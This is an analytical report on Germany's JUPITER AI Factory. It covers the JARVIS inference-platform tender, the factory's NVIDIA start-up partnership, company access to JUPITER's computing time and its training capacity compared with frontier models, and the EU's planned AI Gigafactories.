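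An island needs several nodes because large models can be too big for one node's GPU memory. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models that CORDIS mentions, has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 GB with 8-bit numbers. The four GPUs in a JUPITER node have 384 GB of fast memory in total, so the model would need two nodes just to store its parameters.

The plan also rests on a prediction about how people would use AI. CORDIS cites "test-time compute", in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. Fraunhofer IAIS describes models that weigh several strategies and choose the best. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, it produces 21 times as many tokens as the answer alone. It also has to keep data about all of them in memory, which in a typical model with 8 billion parameters takes about 0.13 MB per token, or 1.4 GB for the request. Fifty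 such requests at once would need about 70 GB, several times as much as the model itself.

That prediction has held up well, as most leading models now reason in this way. CORDIS goes further and expects the trend to make close integration of training and inference hardware "virtually essential". The argument is convincing for developers who train reasoning models through reinforcement learning, because the models have to generate huge numbers of attempts and learn from the successful ones, and a fast link between the two systems saves time. The argument is much weaker for finished products. The hospital firm only has to copy a 16 GB file once, so its model could run just as well in a commercial data centre or in the hospital.

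### Buying JARVIS

Jülich started looking for a supplier for JARVIS on 1 July 2026, eight months into JAIF's grant. Its tender notice, Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JARVIS Eine zentrale Plattform für KI Inferenz* (2026), gives an estimated contract value of €23.1 million. Suppliers had until 5 August to ask to take part, and the contract should start on 1 March 2027. Jülich chose a negotiated procedure, in which it discusses offers with selected bidders before deciding. It doesn't appear to have announced a winner by early December 2026.

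The estimate is below JARVIS's €30 million budget, but tender estimates in the EU exclude value-added tax. If Jülich has to pay the German rate of 19%, the cost rises to about €27.5 million. The contract covers the computers, racks, cooling, installation and five years of maintenance. On the rough assumption that all this costs about €50,000 per AI processor, JARVIS would have about 460 processors, or 2% of the number in the Booster.

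Jülich now wants a mixed system with several specialised parts, and the notice doesn't mention the islands of 4 to 16 nodes. One part is a large, tightly connected group of processors for running the most advanced models. Another must support confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data while a program is using it, even from the machine's operator. That would suit the hospital firm, whose customers may not want to send patient notes to an outside data centre.

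The commitment to European technology is fairly loose. CORDIS describes various experimental components of European origin, and the tender specifies European technology and supply chains "wherever possible". Jülich could therefore buy mostly foreign processors and still meet its own terms.

No opening date is public. If delivery, installation and testing take six months from the start of the contract, JARVIS would open around September 2027, 14 months before JAIF's grant ends. The five years of maintenance suggest that Jülich intends to run JARVIS well beyond the end of the project.

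It is also unclear whether outside firms will be able to run commercial services on JARVIS. JAIF's catalogue includes hosting for custom models, and the tender refers to "customers", which suggests they might. But Forschungszentrum Jülich calls the system a pilot for experiments with hardware, software and ways of operating it. A paid medical service needs guaranteed availability, support at night and a price that will last for years, and JAIF doesn't appear to have published terms for any of these. The hospital firm could reasonably plan to test its product on JARVIS but should arrange to run the paid version elsewhere.

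### What is available so far

Most services in the catalogue are still only planned. In mid-2026, EuroHPC JU's page listed the availability date for JAIF's services as "NA". In September, JAIF opened a new website and invited start-ups to take a survey, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JAIF News* (2026). The survey may help JAIF choose which services to build first, but it also suggests that, ten months into a three-year project, JAIF had not yet decided.

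Some official descriptions suggest the project is further along. *JUPITER AI Factory (JAIF)* (2026), a June entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, lists the factory as active and includes "inference partitions" among its services. Jülich hadn't invited bids for JARVIS by then, so the entry probably describes the intended service.

According to its website, the Jülich Supercomputing Centre already offers AI consulting for industry and the public sector, training courses and guidance on processing personal data. IPB's *Training Workshop on Scaling Deep Learning Models* announced a three-day online course on scaling up deep learning, scheduled for 8–10 September 2026, for researchers and developers who want to move their work from local computers to a supercomputer. The announcement presents the course as the centre's own, so it isn't clear whether it counts as JAIF training. Fraunhofer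 FIT's Learning Center is still developing JAIF's own courses for people with different levels of knowledge, with support from Fraunhofer's certification body for professionals.

Jülich also has some experience running models for others. Its Blablador service hosts EVE-Instruct, a language model for Earth observation, in a collaboration with Pi School, an AI centre in Rome, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Helmholtz Blablador Hosts EVE* (2026). This shows that Jülich can host an outside partner's model without JARVIS, but it is weaker evidence that Jülich could support a commercial product with paying customers.

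JAIF doesn't appear to have published how many firms it has advised or what they built. ISC High Performance advertised a JAIF project poster with "initial results" in June 2026, but the published summary doesn't include any. heise online reported in 2025 that the OpenGPT-X project had already trained its language model Teuken-7B on JUPITER. That work took place before JAIF's grant began. It was probably further training, because the project had released the model in November 2024, before JUPITER was installed.

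### The collaboration with NVIDIA

On 28 October 2026, JAIF announced a collaboration with NVIDIA Inception, the chipmaker's support programme for start-ups, which gives members developer tools, training and contact with investors and technical experts. According to idw's *JUPITER AI Factory Collaborates with NVIDIA to Support Startups and SMEs* (2026), start-ups will be able to reach JAIF through Inception's online portal as well as the usual application channels, and NVIDIA will offer JAIF's users training and mentoring, including hackathons where experts help teams speed up their programs.

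JAIF presents the collaboration as an expansion of its "infrastructure and range of services", but the details concern access and training and include no figure for extra processors or computing time. The training was still being planned. The most immediate benefit is probably publicity, since Inception already has contact with the kind of start-up JAIF wants to attract.

France had a similar arrangement first. Its AI Factory announced a programme with Inception in November 2025 and launched it on 18 June 2026, according to GENCI's *AI Factory France × NVIDIA Program Launches at VivaTech* (2026). GENCI, the French supercomputing agency that leads the factory, said that another European AI Factory would soon join "under the same model". JAIF made its announcement four months later, so it was probably the factory GENCI meant.

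The French programme gives free access to NVIDIA-based supercomputers to Inception members that do open research and base their R&D in Europe. Access to machines in other countries depends on agreements between the factories. JAIF's announcement refers more generally to free computing time for start-ups and SMEs. The hospital firm may not want to publish its model, so it should ask whether the open-research condition also applies in Jülich. If it does, the firm can still use the ordinary industrial routes.

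In an early example from the French programme, Pleias, a start-up that builds open AI software, used a grant of computing time on the French supercomputer Jean Zay and help from NVIDIA's engineers to create Nemotron-Personas-France and a Belgian counterpart. Its chief executive, Anastasia Stasenko, credited the combination of computing time and expert help. Nemotron is NVIDIA's brand for open models and datasets, so the public grant also helped extend NVIDIA's product range.

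JAIF nevertheless describes its services as "vendor-neutral". This is fair in the limited sense that companies can apply for time without joining Inception and can take a finished model to other hardware. But JUPITER's Booster runs on NVIDIA chips, the new courses will come from NVIDIA, and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre has long run a joint laboratory with the company. Start-ups that learn on NVIDIA's tools and tune their programs for its chips will find it more expensive to switch later.

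Neutrality matters more because JAIF announced the collaboration while Jülich was still choosing a supplier for JARVIS, and NVIDIA's processors are an obvious candidate for that contract. There is no sign that one affected the other. But JAIF could support its claim to neutrality by publishing how it scored the bids, and by offering advice and courses for any European processors JARVIS ends up using.

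## Judging JUPITER as a public machine for training AI

The EU wants European companies and researchers to train AI models on the supercomputers it built for science. EuroHPC JU expects the largest AI Factories to have about 25,000 advanced AI processors each, and JUPITER already has about 24,000. Its value for AI training depends on how much of it companies can use, how large a model it can train, who has trained on it so far, and whether it makes Europe less dependent on foreign suppliers.

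### How much of JUPITER companies can get

Germany and EuroHPC JU each control half of JUPITER's computing time, according to Jülich Supercomputing Centre's *Current Status and Future Directions* (2024). The Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, an alliance of Germany's three national computing centres, distributes the German half free of charge after peer review. In a June 2025 presentation, EuroHPC JU set aside up to 30% of its own share for industrial innovation and up to 25% for AI in science. AI companies could therefore get up to 15% of JUPITER's total computing time, the equivalent of about 3,600 GPUs.

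| Share of JUPITER | Part of the machine | Equivalent in GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| German half | 50% | 12,000 |
| EuroHPC JU, industrial innovation | up to 15% | up to 3,600 |
| EuroHPC JU, AI for science and EU projects | up to 12.5% | up to 3,000 |
| EuroHPC JU, everything else | at least 22.5% | at least 5,400 |

Over a year, 3,600 GPUs provide about 31.5 million GPU hours, enough for 13 grants of 2.4 million hours or 630 of the largest Fast Lane grants.

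Companies may get much less than this, because the 30% is a ceiling. The limit applies to EuroHPC JU's time on all its machines combined, so EuroHPC JU could offer companies time mainly on LUMI or MareNostrum 5 and keep JUPITER for science. But companies in EU-funded research projects can also use the science share.

EU state aid rules also limit commercial use to 20% of JUPITER's annual capacity, or about 4,800 GPUs, according to TechCentral.ie's *Red tape and complex funding model leave Germany’s Jupiter supercomputer underused* (2026), which summarises reporting by the German newspaper Handelsblatt. If all of EuroHPC JU's industrial grants count as commercial use, they could take up three-quarters of that allowance, leaving about 1,200 GPUs for commercial work in the German half.

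So far, the bigger problem for companies has been getting access at all. On the day of JUPITER's inauguration, the German digital industry association Bitkom called for easier access for companies and start-ups (*„Jupiter“ stärkt Deutschlands digitale Souveränität*, 2025). Companies then had no access for several months, TechCentral.ie reported in July 2026. The funders had disagreed about who should pay for training large models, and lawyers had only recently settled the terms for commercial use. Jülich was still working out a non-profit price, which could be well below what commercial clouds charge.

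### What the whole machine could train

The earlier estimate of 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations per GPU hour also gives a figure for the whole Booster. If all 24,000 GPUs trained models for a year without a break, they would perform:

24,000 × 8,760 hours × 1.44 × 10^18 ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, this would be enough to train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 32 trillion tokens. The companies' 15% would be enough to train one with about 600 billion parameters.

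Three well-known models help put these figures in context. The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its open model DeepSeek-V3 for others to calculate its training computation, and Meta reported a total for Llama 3.1 405B. The only figure for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI.

| Model | Training computation | Time on the whole Booster | Time on 3,600 GPUs |
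|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 days | 26 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 46 days | 10 months |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | 20 months | 11 years |

These times are slightly optimistic. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million GPU hours for its model on chips similar to JUPITER's, compared with the 2.3 million estimated here. The times also exclude the failed experiments that precede a successful run.

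JUPITER is therefore too small to train frontier models, which compete with the best in the world. Grok 4 is more than a year old, and Epoch AI has estimated that the computation used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. If it has grown fourfold a year since Grok 4, a leading model in late 2026 would need about 3.5 × 10^27 operations, which would take the whole Booster more than 11 years.

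The largest company clusters are also far bigger than JUPITER. In October 2025, Amazon announced that a cluster it had built for Anthropic had nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own AI chips. These chips are slower than JUPITER's, but the cluster has about 20 times as many.

In September 2025, Thomas Lippert called JUPITER the first supercomputer in Europe that could be considered internationally competitive for training AI, SpaceDaily reported. That is a fair description compared with other public machines or the clusters used to train good open models, but not compared with the clusters of the leading American companies.

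The EU has nevertheless tried to have a frontier model trained on its public machines. In February 2026, the Commission opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to train a model equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters. The winner gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC JU's total computing capacity for a year, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). If that total were equal to three JUPITERs, the winner would have about 1,800 GPUs and could perform 2.3 × 10^25 operations, roughly a twentieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

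That budget could still produce a model of the required size. The call recommends a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. A 400-billion-parameter model that uses 20 billion at a time could be trained on 10 trillion tokens in about 830,000 GPU hours, whereas a conventional model of the same size would need about 13 million hours for 8 trillion tokens. But the winning model is also supposed to outperform state-of-the-art systems on a range of tasks. The winner would have much less computation than the leading companies use, so it could probably meet this goal only in areas those companies neglect, such as smaller European languages.

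JUPITER is large enough for most other AI projects. Few European companies need a general-purpose model that competes with the world's best. A company that wants a translation model, a model of factory sensor data or an open model for its own language could train it with a small fraction of the companies' share.

### Who has trained on it so far

The best-documented AI training on JUPITER comes from science. Researchers at Jülich trained a model of the human brain's structure on 6.5 petabytes of data from 21 post-mortem brains, according to ChatAI's *Inside JUPITER*. They used 4,096 of JUPITER's chips for less than five days, or at most about 490,000 GPU hours. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* describes the team's next step, an AI agent that helps scientists question brain data. The project is good evidence that JUPITER can run a training job across thousands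 of chips, but weaker evidence of open access, because the team works at the centre that operates the machine.

Several language-model projects have also received time:

- **OpenEuroLLM**, a European project to build open language models, received more than 10 million GPU hours on JUPITER, LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5, as OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced in December. The announcement doesn't divide the hours among the machines. The whole grant equals about 17 days of JUPITER's Booster.
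- **The University of Edinburgh** planned to use JUPITER to generate synthetic data for models that can reason over long documents in any language, according to NVIDIA.
- **Tilde**, a Latvian language technology company, got access by applying through the EU while German start-ups were still waiting, according to TechCentral.ie. The article doesn't give the size of the grant or name a model.

EuroHPC JU's *EuroDistil-Compact* lists a more recent award of 90,000 node hours on the Booster, or 360,000 GPU hours, from August 2026 to February 2027. The title refers to a multilingual language model with 3 billion parameters, but the description is of a University of Wuppertal project that trains image models to map trees from aerial photographs. The description is probably correct, since the University of Wuppertal's *Zwei neue und gleichzeitig bekannte Gesichter in unserem Team* mentions time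 on JUPITER for computer vision. The grant has the maximum size and the usual length for the AI for Science route, which suggests that researchers can now get time on JUPITER through it, although the call text doesn't name the machine.

Tilde is the only company among these examples, and public totals don't show how typical it is. EuroHPC JU (2025) counted 2,334 projects and more than 145 million node hours across all its systems in five years, but these figures don't separate JUPITER from older machines or companies from universities. To judge JAIF, the public would need to know how many companies have applied to use JUPITER, how long they waited, and how many GPU hours they have used.

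A consortium of German research institutions trained Soofi S, a prominent open language model with 31.6 billion parameters, entirely on Deutsche Telekom's commercial AI cloud rather than on JUPITER, according to The Decoder (2026). The model did better than other fully open models in German, English and programming tests. The consortium later documented a contamination incident, which usually means that test material got into the training data, so these results call for some caution.

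Soofi S is the kind of model that JUPITER could train. Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi S 30B-A3B* (2026) presents it as a "sovereign" model trained on German infrastructure, so its makers had much the same goals as JAIF. Their choice of Telekom's data centre in Munich shows that a public machine has to compete on convenience and timing, even for publicly minded projects. It doesn't prove that JUPITER was unsuitable, because the Munich centre opened in February 2026, when JUPITER was only just due for full acceptance.

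In November 2026, Telekom announced that it would double the number of chips at the Munich site and increase its capacity to 20 megawatts because the first stage was fully booked, the Bayerische Staatszeitung reported. The expanded site will have slightly more power than JUPITER's Booster drew in its speed test, and it has newer chips. Its customers include Siemens and Daimler Trucks. Their willingness to pay suggests that German industry wants computing power, and that JAIF's difficulty is providing it on terms companies can use.

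JUPITER's slow start also had technical causes. TechCentral.ie lists faults in cooling, power supply and processor integration, which are common in new supercomputers, and a shortage of GPU specialists in Germany. JAIF's courses and advisers could help with the shortage. The ageing hardware is harder to fix, because newer data centres already use NVIDIA's more powerful Blackwell chips.

Scientists have made good use of the machine in the meantime. A climate model on JUPITER won a Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, in November 2025, and Forschungszentrum Jülich reported two more nominations a year later. Giving companies such as AI start-ups a much larger share of JUPITER's computing time would take hours away from valuable research like this.

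### Whether it makes Europe less dependent

EuroHPC JU (2025) argues that JUPITER will strengthen Europe's "technological sovereignty", its ability to run important technology without depending on others. The argument is strongest for control over the machine, because European public bodies paid for it, a German research centre operates it, and European rules determine who can use it and how users must protect personal data.

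American cloud companies can't offer the same assurance. In a June 2026 report to the European Parliament, the Commission warned that relying on large foreign cloud providers exposes data to access by other countries and puts the continuity of services at risk. The EU's five largest cloud providers are all American, according to the same report, as quoted in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). A hospital that trains a model on JUPITER avoids both risks during training. It may still face them if it then runs the model on an American cloud, and JAIF's alternative, JARVIS, isn't ready yet.

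The case is much weaker for hardware supply, because the Booster runs on American chips. NVIDIA can't take back chips that Jülich already has, so the dependence matters most for spare parts, software updates and the next machine. In January 2025, the US government issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to many countries, including Poland, which now has two AI Factories. The next administration withdrew the rule in May, before it took effect.

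EuroHPC JU is trying to develop European alternatives. It says it funds DARE, a project to design European processors for future supercomputers. But JUPITER's European Rhea1 chips have been delayed, which is a reason to doubt that replacements for NVIDIA's chips will come soon. Until they do, Europe can decide how to use JUPITER's AI hardware but will have little control over where such hardware comes from.

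A shortage of computing power is also only part of the problem. American institutions produced 40 notable AI models in 2024, Chinese ones 15 and European ones three, according to Stanford University figures cited in The Brussels Times' *EU launches supercomputer to boost AI development*. JUPITER can make up for some of the shortage of chips, but it doesn't address private investment, in which the United States is far ahead, or electricity, which can cost two to three times as much in the EU as in the United States or China.

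### The AI Gigafactories

The EU's response to JUPITER's limited size is a larger class of site, the AI Gigafactory. When JUPITER opened, Holger Hoos of RWTH Aachen, a JAIF partner, told Handelsblatt (2025) that it was a foundation stone, but that a competitive AI ecosystem also needed a Gigafactory, partly to give industry easier access to large amounts of computing power.

EuroHPC JU opened the call for up to seven Gigafactories on 30 July 2026. Gigafactories differ from AI Factories in size, ownership and how they receive public funding.

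| | JAIF and JUPITER | An AI Gigafactory |
|---|---|---|
| AI processors | About 24,000 | At least 100,000 |
| Power | 17 MW for the Booster in its speed test | About 100–250 MW |
| Cost | About €500 million for JUPITER and €55 million for JAIF | €4–5 billion |
| Owner and operator | Public bodies | Consortia led by industry |
| Public money | Pays for the machine and services | Buys computing time in advance |
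| Main users | Researchers, with a limited share for companies | Paying customers, plus users of the publicly bought time |

Under this model, private investors pay to build the site, and the EU and national governments promise to buy some of its computing time. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) calls this public money an "anchor customer" that makes the investment less risky. The EU will commit at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, and participating countries must at least match it, according to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an analysis by the digital policy organisation Open Future.

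Much of the money is still uncertain. The Commission speaks of €10 billion in public funding and hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. But Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the EU has so far committed only about €1 billion. Another €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. The rest of the €10 billion is presumably matching money from national governments.

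Open Future objects that the sites may end up serving the companies whose dominance they are supposed to reduce. The tender allows hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to be major early customers, and their services may fall outside the sovereignty conditions. The tender requires any site that relies on a few large customers to have a plan, with deadlines, to attract more users from Europe. This safeguard is reasonable in principle, but operators will find it hard to turn away customers who pay for most of the building. JUPITER has less computing power but avoids this problem because it has no investors to repay.

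Investors have doubts about demand. On 22 October 2026, with no bids yet, the Commission extended the deadline for Gigafactory bids from 12 November to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline doesn't prove much, since bidders for large contracts often wait until the end. Stronger evidence is Bernhard's report in *Ausverkauft* that Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, said the tender promised too little use of the capacity. Telekom had just sold out its Munich site, but a Gigafactory would need to fill 5 to 12 times as much capacity as that site will have after its expansion. As of 5 December, the Commission doesn't appear to have announced whether any bids arrived.

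If the Gigafactories go ahead, JAIF could concentrate on smaller projects and on preparing companies for larger ones. A start-up could test its method on JUPITER for free, then buy time at a Gigafactory for a training run that JUPITER can't accommodate. EuroHPC JU says the two programmes complement each other. They will also overlap, because Gigafactories are supposed to offer support services and give particular attention to start-ups and SMEs. JAIF's clearest advantages would be free computing time and close links to scientists who combine AI with simulation.

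EuroHPC JU plans to choose the Gigafactories in early 2027 and expects them to start operating within 18 months, so the first may open in the second half of 2028. JAIF's grant ends in October 2028, so its funders will probably have to decide whether to extend it before they know how many of JAIF's users would move to a Gigafactory.
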